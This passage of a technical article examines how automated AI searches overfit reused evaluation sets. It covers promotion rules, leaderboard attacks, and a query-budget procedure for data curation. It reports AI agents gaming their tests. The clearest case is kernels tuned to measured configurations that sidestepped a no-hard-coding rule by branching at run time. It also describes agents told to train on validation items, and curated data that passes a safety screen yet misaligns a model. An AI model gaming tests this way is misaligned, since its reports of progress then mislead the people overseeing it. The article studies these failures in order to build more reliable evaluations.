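where $d$ is the share of items on which the two systems differ. Similar systems are easier to compare, because fewer items add noise. Take 5,000 items, one candidate per round, $\alpha=0.05$ and systems that differ on 4% of items. The smallest detectable gain is 0.9 points in the first test, 1.4 points in the fifth test after three promotions, and 2.3 points in the fiftieth test after six. In that last case the candidate would have to win roughly 155 of the 200 items on which the systems differ. If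 the systems differed on 20% of items, all three figures would more than double, to 2.0, 3.0 and 5.1 points.

Sun and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for a class of rules that promote a candidate when its standardized gain passes a preset threshold. In their construction, the agent adds a random, worthless change to each genuine improvement. It sizes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the worthless change happens to raise the score on the evaluation items. The agent can then tell from the decisions alone which changes were lucky, and it combines those changes into a final candidate with no real gain. If the thresholds rise too slowly with the number of promotions, this candidate almost certainly passes.

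A "real" improvement here still means a higher score from the same evaluator on unlimited items, so a change that exploits a judge's leniency can earn a valid promotion. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) also distinguishes testing on new tasks from using an independent grader. Of the 90 studies it examined that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, 60% reported a test on tasks not used for selection.

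### Fewer false promotions, and fewer promotions

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter language model proposed up to eight changes to a small classification program. The researchers ran every method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation items and 30 times with 10,000. They called a promotion false if it brought no gain on 50,000 held-out items that no method could use. The results below are for REUSE and four of the seven other methods, with 2,000 evaluation items.

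| Promotion rule | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Real gain of the final system, in points | Overstatement of that gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured gain | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Largest measured gain, editing one of the top four systems (Elite) | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Paired test, 5% divided among all 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
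| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

With 10,000 items, REUSE made 177 promotions, again none of them false, while the simplest rule made 71 false promotions out of 426.

Correcting for adaptivity may not have caused the drop from 20.7% to zero. The strict paired test does not correct for adaptivity and gives the agent full evaluation scores, yet it also produced no false promotions at either size. An ordinary 5% test eliminated most false promotions. The experiment therefore supports testing each change, but does not show whether a search like this one needs the extra protection against adaptive reuse.

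False promotions also did little harm to the final system. The simplest rule ended with the same real gain as REUSE, and its reported gain was only 0.43 points too high. A team that only wants a good model might accept that, but about one in five promotions would be false, which matters if the team wants to know which of its filters work.

REUSE misses some improvements in exchange for its reliability, although the table shows little of this. In the main experiment, its agent could build up a draft over many rounds on a development set of 20,000 examples, and REUSE tested the draft on the evaluation set only when it already looked good, so each promotion could contain several small improvements. Sun and colleagues also tried a variant that tested a single change in every round. It made 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 items and 100 with 10,000 items. The 5% test made 193 and 243 promotions,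 nearly all of them real improvements, so the variant must have missed many.

Another comparison isolates the effect of the evaluation-set test. The researchers used 10,000 evaluation items, cut the development set to 500 examples, and relaxed the screening so that poor candidates got through. REUSE made 47 promotions and rejected all nine candidates that had no real gain. The same procedure without the test made six false promotions in ten runs.

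The gain that REUSE can certify is also much smaller than the gain it achieves. It uses the other half of each error budget to compute a lower limit on the gain from each promotion. With 2,000 items, these limits added up to 0.92 points on average, while the real gain was 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the first one certified more, 3.10 points, because it needs one error margin instead of one per promotion. With 10,000 items, the direct comparison certified 5.33 of the 7.19 points gained.

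### When there are many ways to be best

All of these methods rely on improvements being rare. Improvements in a single score are rare because it can't keep rising by a clear margin for long. But if a team compares models on several benchmarks without settling how to weight them, a model can be the best under one weighting and mediocre under another.

Allouah and Duchi measure this by frontier capacity, the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by at least a margin $\gamma$ under some permitted weighting. They give an example with two criteria, written here as error rates.

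| Model | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Under equal weights, model 2 beats model 1 by 0.1 and model 3 is no improvement. But if all the weight is on criterion 2, model 3 beats the others by at least 0.3. All three can therefore set a record by a margin of 0.1, whereas a ranking by the average would record only the first two.

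With a single score, frontier capacity is at most $1+1/\gamma$, which is 51 models when the margin $\gamma$ is 2 points. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, capacity grows linearly with the number of criteria $d$, reaching 401 for eight criteria at the same margin. If they can use any weighted average of the criteria, it can grow exponentially with $d$. In a simulation with 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed 4,096 models that could each be the best in turn.

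Every new record can reveal a little about the evaluation set. In the proof, an analyst takes a sequence of models that each set a new record, attaches a small adaptive query to each one, and asks for the best score under the weighting that favours that model. The answer reveals the query's average, so a system that tracks the best score under every weighting has to answer all the queries. At a fixed accuracy, the required evaluation set therefore grows as $\sqrt k$ once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\ln k$. With a fixed number of criteria, it grows only as $\ln k$.

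Reporting only which model won does not avoid this problem. The analyst can submit two models whose scores are the same except that one includes the unknown average and the other includes a threshold the analyst chose. The winner shows which of the two is larger, so the analyst can repeat the comparison with new thresholds and find the average by binary search.

The router attacks on four language-model benchmarks show the same mechanism. Far more routers received feedback when the benchmarks published task scores than when they published only new records in the total score. The table gives the average number of routers that received feedback per trial and the final router's average rank among the original models.

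| Benchmark | Criteria | Random routers with feedback, total score | Random routers with feedback, task scores | Rank on reused items, task scores | Rank on held-out items, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 2.2 | 1,018 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 2.3 | 529 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 0.01 | 12,964 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1.8 | 1,787 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

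Requiring a minimum margin reduces false wins, but less so when there are several criteria. On HELM Capabilities, when a router had to beat every earlier submission by more than half a point under some weighting, false wins fell to 67% with task scores and to 8% with total scores. Larger margins would also hide real improvements.

Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder that publishes a noisy set of scores only if a model is a clear improvement under some weighting of the criteria. The rule has to check every permitted weighting, including those nobody has asked about yet, because a model that scores poorly under the current weighting may be the best under a later one. With few criteria, the size of the evaluation set it needs still grows slowly with the number of models, but it rises steeply with the number of criteria and the desired accuracy.

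Many curation loops, including the one Kang and colleagues tested, return a score for every benchmark. In a search of only ten runs, the difference between $\ln k$ and $\sqrt k$ is small, and the theory does not specify the constants. Counting the possible sequences of answers gives a more concrete comparison. Suppose 5,000 items are divided equally among eight benchmarks. At 95% confidence, the final model's average score is within the following limits.

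| Feedback after each run | Limit after 10 runs, in points | Limit after 50 runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One bit about the average | 3 | 6 |
| One bit about each benchmark | 7 | 17 |
| Exact average | 9 | 21 |
| Exact score on each benchmark | 22 | 50 |

These are worst-case limits, and an ordinary search may stay far from them. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running a Ladder, which would explain why reused test sets sometimes remain reliable. An agent that reads eight scores and changes its data mixture to improve the weakest one is reacting to more than clear improvements. It can still receive detailed scores if they come from a separate development set, as in REUSE, and the evaluation set returns only one bit about an average whose weights the team chose before the search.

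## How much overfitting real searches show

After 50 exact scores on 5,000 items, the worst-case limit on the error is 21 points, far more than most curation projects gain. An ordinary search may overfit much less. Researchers measure the overfitting by comparing scores on a reused test with scores on items not used in the search.

### New images for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each benchmark by drawing images from the original sources and repeating the original labelling procedures. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on them, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

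A drop like this has three possible parts. Let $\hat A$ be a model's accuracy on the old images and $A$ its accuracy on the whole population they came from, and let $\hat A'$ and $A'$ be the same for the new images. Then

$$\hat A-\hat A'=(\hat A-A)+(A-A')+(A'-\hat A').$$

The first part is sampling luck, including any that years of tuning have added. The second is positive if the new images are harder, and the third is sampling error, about 1 point here. Nobody can separate the first two parts for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared many. If tuning had inflated scores on the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most, but they generally lost fewer percentage points than older models.

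| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model on the old images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Across all models, each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. The models' ranking barely changed. The researchers attribute the drops in accuracy mainly to harder images, because models nearly regained their original ImageNet accuracy on the easiest of the new candidate images.

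However, the comparison of drops depends on the scale. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's nearly doubled. The stable ranking is better evidence against heavy overfitting, because a model whose lead depended on particular images would have fallen behind on new ones. Overfitting of less than a percentage point could still have gone undetected.

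A curation team that collects a fresh set faces the same ambiguity, so it should also score the baseline on that set. If the scores of the baseline and the curated model fall by the same amount, the new items are probably just harder.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle mostly avoids this ambiguity by randomly splitting one test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition and their private scores only afterwards. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

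In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points in either direction, and these differences centred on zero. Five competitions had larger differences. One did not split its data randomly, another used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items.

The best submissions might have adapted most to the public items, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% separately. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, which drew 24,532 submissions on 59,657 public items, this group scored about a point higher on the public items than on the private ones. A vote over as many random guessers would gain about 20 points on a yes/no test of that size. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the submissions came from many teams and no team saw every score. In a speech recognition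 competition, the top submissions did about a point better on the private part.

The researchers also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially among the top submissions, which points to mild overfitting. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many probably came from similar models. Based on the overall pattern, the researchers suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

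*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) similarly reports that public and private scores on the platform usually move in parallel, with considerable variance. A more aggressive search can overfit more. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a particle physics competition that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and led the public ranking but finished eighth.

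A one-point error would not change most of these competitions' conclusions, but it could be serious in curation, where gains can be smaller than that. In Kang and colleagues' ten-round session, the agent gained only 0.68 points by revising its first policy.

### Why ordinary searches overfit so little

Bertran and colleagues review several explanations. Mania and colleagues argue that the models people submit make very similar predictions. Chance then produces smaller differences between their scores, as in the earlier example of two models that differ on 4% of items. Feldman and colleagues show that tests with many possible answers per item take more queries to overfit.

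Zrnic and Hardt instead model the analyst as someone who reacts mostly to recent results or stays close to where they started. The vote over 500 guessers requires giving every earlier score equal weight, so an analyst with a short memory would not find it. This explanation may fit automated agents less well, because an agent can keep a complete log and search it.

Arora and Zhang consider how many words it would take to describe the final model to a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that came out of work on the benchmark. If a few words are enough, the model can't contain much information about particular test items. This can be true even after a search that used thousands of scores, if it ended with a familiar architecture and a few standard settings.

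### Passing on a strategy in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested this last explanation with AI agents, which, unlike people, can start again with no memory of earlier work. An explorer agent repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set whose items it could not read. Each time the explorer set a new best score, a second agent read its records and wrote a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens describing the strategy.

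A third agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It could not see the explorer's program or the validation set, and it was told not to do any tuning. If its model scored as well as the explorer's on the validation set, the explorer's score could not have depended on details of the validation items that were missing from the prompt.

The researchers counted a result as reproduced if the reproducer's validation score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms.

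| Task | Validation items | New best results | Reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Classifying artificial gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 8 | 7 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 7 | 5 |
| Training an image generator (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
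| Training a reward model (HH-RLHF) | 5,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Training a language model (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 41 | 38 |

Doubling the limit to 64 tokens gave the same total. The explorers' scores also stayed close to their scores on a holdout set that no agent could query, which is more direct evidence that they had not overfitted much. In Sun and colleagues' forest-type experiment, the simplest promotion rule overstated the final gain by less than half a point.

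The result of 38 out of 41 is less impressive than it sounds, because the 5% margin is generous. On the sentiment task, reproducers with an empty prompt reached 91.1% accuracy and explorers that received only one-bit feedback finished at 94.3%, so the empty prompt would count as a success. The same is true of the census task. The reward-modelling task used HH-RLHF, a collection of Anthropic's comparisons between pairs of assistant answers. The explorer's first model on that task had a log-loss of 0.672 on the holdout set, where lower is better. Guessing would have scored 0.693, which was within the margin at that stage.

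On other tasks, the prompts clearly carried useful information. Empty prompts gave 61.8% accuracy on the gene-expression data, compared with 74.9% for the final model under one-bit feedback. For the language model, the researchers shortened the prompt in steps and gave each version to five reproducers. The strategy included about 30 non-default choices, but performance stayed about the same when the prompt was cut to 16 tokens. Performance fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the prompt no longer specified the batch size and two details of the network.

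A short prompt works because the reproducer already knows much about machine learning. Some of that knowledge comes from years of published work on these same benchmarks. Arora and Zhang require that their referee has not seen such work. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the validation and holdout items are random halves of the same public evaluation set. If the field's standard methods had overfitted to the whole set, both scores would be too high, and the gap between them would not reveal the overfitting. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on data collected after the agent's training.

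They also ran a stress test to check whether overfitted results would fail to reproduce. They let explorers read the validation items and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For five of the tasks, they also shrank the validation set, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10. The explorers set 102 new best results, and 38 of these were more than 10% better on the validation set than on the holdout set. None of the 38 reproduced from a 128-token prompt. Six of the other 64 also failed to reproduce, so the check wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable results.

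The explorers had overfitted by training on the validation items. A reproducer without those items could hardly match the explorers' results, and it had instructions to ignore any advice to use them. The stress test therefore shows that this check catches flagrant cheating, but it is weak evidence that the check would catch a false gain of 2 points built up through many queries.

### Kernels tuned to their test

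*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found far more failures in a different kind of search, for faster kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) worked on 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography, for 10 to 15 rounds each. In every round, a model saw how its kernel had performed on about three configurations, such as problem sizes, and wrote a new version. The search kept the new version if its overall score was higher.

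After each search, Gallego ran the final kernel on a configuration that the search had not measured. In 53 cases, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of these, or 30%, the improvement did not carry over to the new configuration. No one had told the models to exploit the test, and the task descriptions asked for code that would work on any configuration.

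| Cause | Cases | Speed-up in one case, measured configurations | Speed-up in that case, new configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to the measured configurations | 9 | 8.1 times | 0.9 times |
| Wrong results outside the measured configurations | 2 | 36.5 times | Wrong answer |
| Method that suited only the measured data | 3 | 6.9 times | 1.02 times |
| Hardware already at its limit on the new configuration | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.01 times |

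In the example in the first row, every measured configuration had a parameter equal to 2. The model wrote a fast path for that value and left slower code for all others. The task description had forbidden hard-coding such values, and the kernel satisfied this rule by reading the value at run time and branching on it. Another kernel had no such branch but ran at a third of the original speed on the new configuration, because a subroutine rewritten for the measured case used too much fast memory there.

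The last two cases in the table are not overfitting, which leaves 14 out of 53, or 26%. But the count misses some overfitting. Four other kernels had special code for the new configuration because the task descriptions had mentioned it, so they passed. When Gallego removed those mentions and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared.

This 30% is not comparable with the gaps on Kaggle. Kaggle's private items are mostly random draws from the same source as the public ones, whereas Gallego deliberately chose a new configuration unlike the measured ones, so some of the failures would count as a change of population in the equation above. There were also only about three configurations to fit, and with so few, the worst-case limit for ten rounds of one-bit feedback is wider than the whole range of possible scores.

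Gallego ran each model once per task, on one type of chip, so the exact rate is uncertain. When he repeated three searches, one reproduced its harmless failure, one overfitted again in a different way, and one did not find its original improvement. Repeats are also rare in studies of recursive self-improvement. Of the 90 that Chen and colleagues examined, only 22% checked the results of two or more reruns of the full search.

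A data-curation policy can favour one kind of test, though it can't add code that recognizes individual test items. When Mizrahi and colleagues matched training data to ten benchmarks, the data selected from one corpus improved results on those ten but not the average across 39 other benchmarks. Testing on new questions from the same ten would not have revealed this.

The effective size of an evaluation set therefore depends on what the team wants to claim. A set of 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks has 5,000 items for a claim about new questions from those benchmarks, but closer to eight for a claim about general ability. If the eight benchmarks were random draws from all possible benchmarks, Hoeffding's limit would be 48 points even for one policy fixed in advance.

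Searches on a few benchmarks can still find methods that work more widely. Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that would raise scores on safety benchmarks, and the best method also held up in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times as large.

### How long a curation policy is

Bertran and colleagues' explanation can apply to a curation project only if a short description can specify the final policy. The length of that description varies widely. If the team could have listed $N$ possible policies in advance, with one training run for each, it takes $\log_2 N$ bits to specify the final one. The fixed-list formula, with $N$ as the number of policies, then gives a 95% limit on the error in that policy's score.

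A policy that sets the shares of five data sources in whole percentage points takes about 22 bits to specify, because there are $\binom{104}{4}$, or about 4.6 million, ways to set them. At the other extreme, a policy can be a list of chosen examples. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, 10,000 examples were chosen from a pool of 665,000. There are $\binom{665{,}000}{10{,}000}$ ways to do this, so the list takes about 75,000 bits, or 7.5 bits per chosen example.

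| Policy | Length in bits | Limit with 5,000 items, in points | Items needed for a limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 thresholds on a fixed score | 7 | 2.9 | 1,700 |
| Shares of five sources | 22 | 4.4 | 3,800 |
| A written rule of 32 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 500 | 19 | 70,000 |
| A list of 10,000 examples out of 665,000 | 75,000 | None below 100 | 10 million |

The third row also gives the formal guarantee for a 32-token prompt. This guarantee is loose because it treats every string of tokens, including nonsense, as equally likely.

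A long list of selected examples can still have a short description. If a team trains a quality classifier without using the evaluation set and keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring examples, anyone with the pool and the classifier can rebuild the list from the cutoff alone. The relevant length is that of the shortest description from which someone who has the pool and the tools, but has seen no evaluation results, could rebuild the list.

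The feedback sets another limit, because a list can't contain more information about the evaluation set than the search received. An exact score on 5,000 yes/no items has 5,001 possible values, which is 12.3 bits. After 49 such scores, a list of 10,000 chosen examples depends on the evaluation set through at most about 600 bits. If each query returned a one-bit answer instead, the limit would be 49 bits. But if the agent learns which items each model failed, a single run can reveal up to 5,000 bits. An agent that reads the questions can fit them without any queries.

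The evidence for mild overfitting thus applies best to searches that use only total scores to choose mixing ratios, thresholds or fixed classifiers. It applies much less to an agent that studies failed items and rewrites training examples, as in the other experiment by Kang and colleagues. That search is closer to the kernel searches, where the feedback was detailed and the candidates could be arbitrarily specific. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data refined over enough attempts can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

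A curation team could adapt the reproduction check by giving a fresh agent the pool and a short description of the policy, having it rebuild the training set without access to the evaluation results, and training a new model on that set. The 5% margin would be far too wide, though. The agent's final score in the ten-round session was 33.74, so any score above 32.05 would pass, including those of some of the random selections. The team would need to train several models on each version of the data and compare the difference between the versions with the spread among repeated runs.

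## A worked query budget for a curation project

The ten-round session with a final score of 33.74 comes from Curation-Bench, a test of how well coding agents choose training data. Kang and colleagues published the score of every model trained in several such sessions, including rejected models. Readers can use these scores to estimate how much of a reported gain is luck and to work out how many queries a similar project could safely make.

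### The loop and its scores

The pool is LLaVA-665K, a public set of 665,298 example conversations from six sources, most of them about an image. In each round, the agent writes a script that picks 10,000 examples. A fixed program fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, for one pass over those examples, starting from the same checkpoint with the same settings each time. It then runs the model on eight benchmarks, rescales the results to roughly 0 to 100 and averages them. A 27-billion-parameter language model grades the answers that need a judge.

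| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples, average of ten runs | 31.9 (standard deviation 0.3) |
| 10,000 random examples, best of the ten runs | 32.5 |
| 10,000 examples, published method ICONS | 33.3 |
| 10,000 examples, published method LESS | 33.6 |
| 10,000 examples, Claude Code, best of ten rounds | 33.7 |
| 100,000 random examples | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

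The figure for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the average of three sessions. Kang and colleagues found that the average result kept rising in longer sessions, up to 50 rounds, the most they tried.

### How much of the lead is luck

Claude Code leads the average random run by 1.8 points, but its score is the best of ten. If ten policies were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best would on average score 1.54 × 0.3, or about 0.5 points, above the mean. Luck can't add more than this on average even if the policies differ in quality, because the winner's random error can't exceed the largest of the ten. Subtracting this 0.5 leaves a lead of about 1.3 points. Comparing Claude Code's best of ten with the best of the ten random runs gives a lead of 1.2 points.

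The true variation between runs may be larger than 0.3. In two sessions, each with a different agent, the agent repeated its best policy so far with a new random seed for drawing the examples. The score fell from 33.12 to 32.32 in one session and from 33.27 to 32.40 in the other. Some fall was likely, because each policy had just set a record and records are partly luck. But two independent runs that differ by 0.8 points suggest a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. With a standard deviation that large, luck could explain 0.9 points, or half of the lead.

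The baseline is also uncertain. Each published session includes its own random selection, and these scored 32.19, 32.38, 32.49 and 32.53. Their average is half a point higher than that of the ten separate runs, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The starter script may have drawn the same lucky examples each time. The session that ended at 33.74 beat its own random selection by 1.4 points, before any allowance for luck.

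The same agent gained only 0.4 points over random selection in each of three variations, two with a different model and one with a different pool. With a standard deviation of 0.3, taking the best of ten could produce a gain that large by chance. In a separate experiment on filtering image–caption pairs for pretraining, the agent raised average accuracy on 38 tasks from 12.5% to 16.6%. Repeated runs on random data varied by about 0.1 points, so chance can't explain that gain.

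A longer search is more likely to include a run that scores well by chance. Among equally good runs, the best of 50 would average about 0.7 points above the mean, 0.2 more than the best of ten. Some of the improvement after round ten would therefore appear even if the agent had learned nothing more.

### What the eight benchmarks can show

Kang and colleagues recommend held-out evaluations to anyone who builds on their work, but they report none for the examples their agents chose from this pool. The final scores come from the same eight benchmarks that guided the search, so they don't show how much of the lead would carry over to new questions or other tasks.

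They also don't list the benchmarks' sizes. OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, has a maximum score of 1,000. On MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, every score in the session above is a multiple of 1/900, which suggests 900 questions.

Sizes matter because the average gives each benchmark the same weight, so an item in a small benchmark counts for more. If benchmark $b$ has $n_b$ items and there are $B$ benchmarks, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average with an effective size of

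$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{B^2}{\sum_b 1/n_b}.$$

Seven benchmarks of 1,000 items and one of 100 have 7,100 items in total but an effective size of about 3,800.

A single benchmark can also move the average a lot. In one session, MMMU fell from 34.7 to 26.0 after a policy change, and that drop alone lowered the average by 1.1 points. The last change the agent kept in the 33.74 session raised the average by only 0.04 points, but MMMU fell by 4.1 and HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, rose by 2.7.

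### How many queries a team can afford

The table below gives the largest number of queries a team can make while every score it relies on stays within a chosen error of its long-run value, with 95% confidence overall. All four columns assume that the evaluation items are drawn independently from the population of interest, that each item's score is between 0 and 1, and that none of the items are in the training data. Each column also has its own assumptions.

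- **Fixed list.** The team names all $k$ policies before it sees any score. The limit is $k\le 0.025\,e^{2n\alpha^2}$ for $n$ items and an error of $\alpha$.
- **Data splitting.** Policies may depend on earlier scores, but each query uses its own $n/k$ items.
- **Added noise.** Every answer contains normal noise, at the level that gives the best guarantee for that cell.
- **One-bit feedback.** The search stops after seven improvements. The formula is the one from Bertran and colleagues, and it covers the score at each improvement.

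For added noise, Rogers and colleagues prove that with noise of variance $1/(2n^2\rho)$ and a failure probability of $\beta$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n\beta}\,\min_{0<\lambda<1}\frac{2\rho kn-\ln(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}}+\frac{1}{2n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{4k}{\beta}}.$$

The first term limits how far the queries can fit the items, and the second covers the noise itself.

| Items | Error in a score, in points | Fixed list | Data splitting | Added noise | One-bit feedback |
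|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1.8 billion | 4 | 0 | 79 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 550 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 2 | over $10^{15}$ | 7 | 0 | about 920 |
| 50,000 | 5 | no practical limit | 34 | 11 | no practical limit |

A zero means the method can't guarantee that accuracy for even one score. One exact score needs about 18,400 items for an error of 1 point, 4,600 for 2 points and 740 for 5 points.

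Added noise does badly because these errors are small. The formula requires about 19,000 items to guarantee one answer to within 5 points. Jung and colleagues show added noise overtaking data splitting on large datasets, but for an error of 10 points. That is larger than the gap between the untrained model and full training in Curation-Bench.

One-bit feedback is the most useful adaptive method in the table, although the larger figures depend on the cap of seven improvements. Without the cap, the budget of 79 queries would fall to 31, and the budget of 920 would fall to 53. With it, a search of 920 queries would probably reach the cap long before the last query.

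A gain is the difference between two scores, so its error can be twice the figure in the table. Ten one-bit queries need about 52,000 items to keep each score within 1 point, and even then a measured gain of 1.8 points could come entirely from the choice of items. These are worst-case limits, and ordinary searches overfit much less, but a team can't use the table to certify gains of the size that Curation-Bench reports.

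### Comparing two models on the same items

REUSE, the method from Sun and colleagues that tests each change, can detect smaller gains because it compares both models on the same items. With 10,000 pass/fail items, one candidate per round, an overall error level of 0.05 and models that disagree on 10% of items, it can reliably detect gains as small as about 1.0 point in round 1 and about 2.4 points in round 50, after five promotions.

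Some benchmarks give partial credit, so the sign test does not apply to them. For those, REUSE promotes a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

$$\frac{2L}{3n}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{2L}{3n}\right)^2+\frac{2vL}{n}},$$

where $L$ grows with the number of rounds and promotions, as before, and $v$ is an upper estimate of the mean squared difference between the two models' item scores. If the mean squared difference is 0.1, to match the 10% disagreement, the candidate needs a measured gain of 1.1 points in round 1 and 2.9 points in round 50.

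In the 33.74 session, the first policy scored 0.68 points more than random selection. By the pass/fail formula, detecting a true gain of that size in round 1 would take about 22,000 items. Detecting a gain the size of the last one, in round 10 after four earlier promotions, would take about 21 million items. An agent that keeps every increase will keep many changes that no realistic evaluation set could confirm.

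### Which part of a gain the budget certifies

A query budget limits only sampling luck. The other possible sources of a gain need separate checks.

| Possible source of the gain | What would reveal it | Result in Curation-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky evaluation items | A query budget or a fresh set | Not measured |
| A lucky training run | Training again with new seeds | About 0.5 of the 1.8 points, perhaps 0.9 |
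| Evaluator error | Human ratings or an independent grader | Not measured |
| Skills that only these benchmarks reward | Other benchmarks | Not measured |

A model from a lucky training run may really be better and keep its score on new questions, unlike one that scored well because of lucky items. But the improvement came from luck rather than the policy, so the policy will probably produce a worse model next time. This is a problem if the team plans to reuse the policy on a larger model, but not if it only wants one good model.

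### A procedure for a curation project

1. **Define the claim and divide the items.** Before any training, the team writes down the final comparison and the smallest gain that would matter. It takes the same number of items from each benchmark, so that none has extra influence on the noise, and splits them at random into a reused set and a fresh set. Bertran and colleagues split most of their evaluation pools in half in this way.

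2. **Set the budget.** The team fixes the maximum number of queries and improvements from the table. A small budget need not cost much performance. LESS, which estimates how much each example would help on the target tasks, scored 33.6 in Curation-Bench for about the same computation as ten agent rounds. It needs sample items from those tasks, which should come from outside both evaluation sets.

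3. **Restrict the feedback.** The reused set returns one bit about the average score, and all other feedback comes from a separate development set. The team also removes every training example that matches an evaluation item. Curation-Bench's own check is looser and blocks a dataset only when exact matches with a benchmark reach 10% or near-duplicates reach 20%.

4. **Repeat the training seeds.** The team trains three models on each policy, averages their scores on each item and returns one bit about the result. This counts as one query, because the averaged item scores still lie between 0 and 1. If single runs vary by 0.3 points, the expected luck of the best of ten policies falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Using the same 30 runs to try 30 policies once each would raise it to 0.6.

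5. **Use the fresh set once.** When the search ends, the team retrains the chosen policy and the baseline with new seeds. Eight runs of each reduce the uncertainty from training to about ±0.3 points. The team then scores the models on the fresh set. With 10,000 fresh items and 10% disagreement, the choice of items adds about ±0.6 points. If the team revises the policy after seeing this result, it needs another fresh set for the next claim.

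6. **Report the search along with the gain.** The report gives the number of queries, the form of feedback, the number of improvements, the number of seeds and the evaluator. It also says whether anyone had used the items before. The guarantee from Sun and colleagues requires the starting system and the development data to be independent of the evaluation set. Public benchmarks may not meet this condition. In some Curation-Bench sessions, the agent had to adapt methods from published papers, whose authors may have tuned them on the same benchmarks.

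In an invented example, a team that followed these steps might report a gain of 1.2 ± 0.7 points over random selection on 10,000 fresh items, after 30 one-bit queries and four improvements. It would also report that it used eight training runs for each selection method and the same judge throughout. Lucky items or a lucky run would then be unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the judge's own errors still could.
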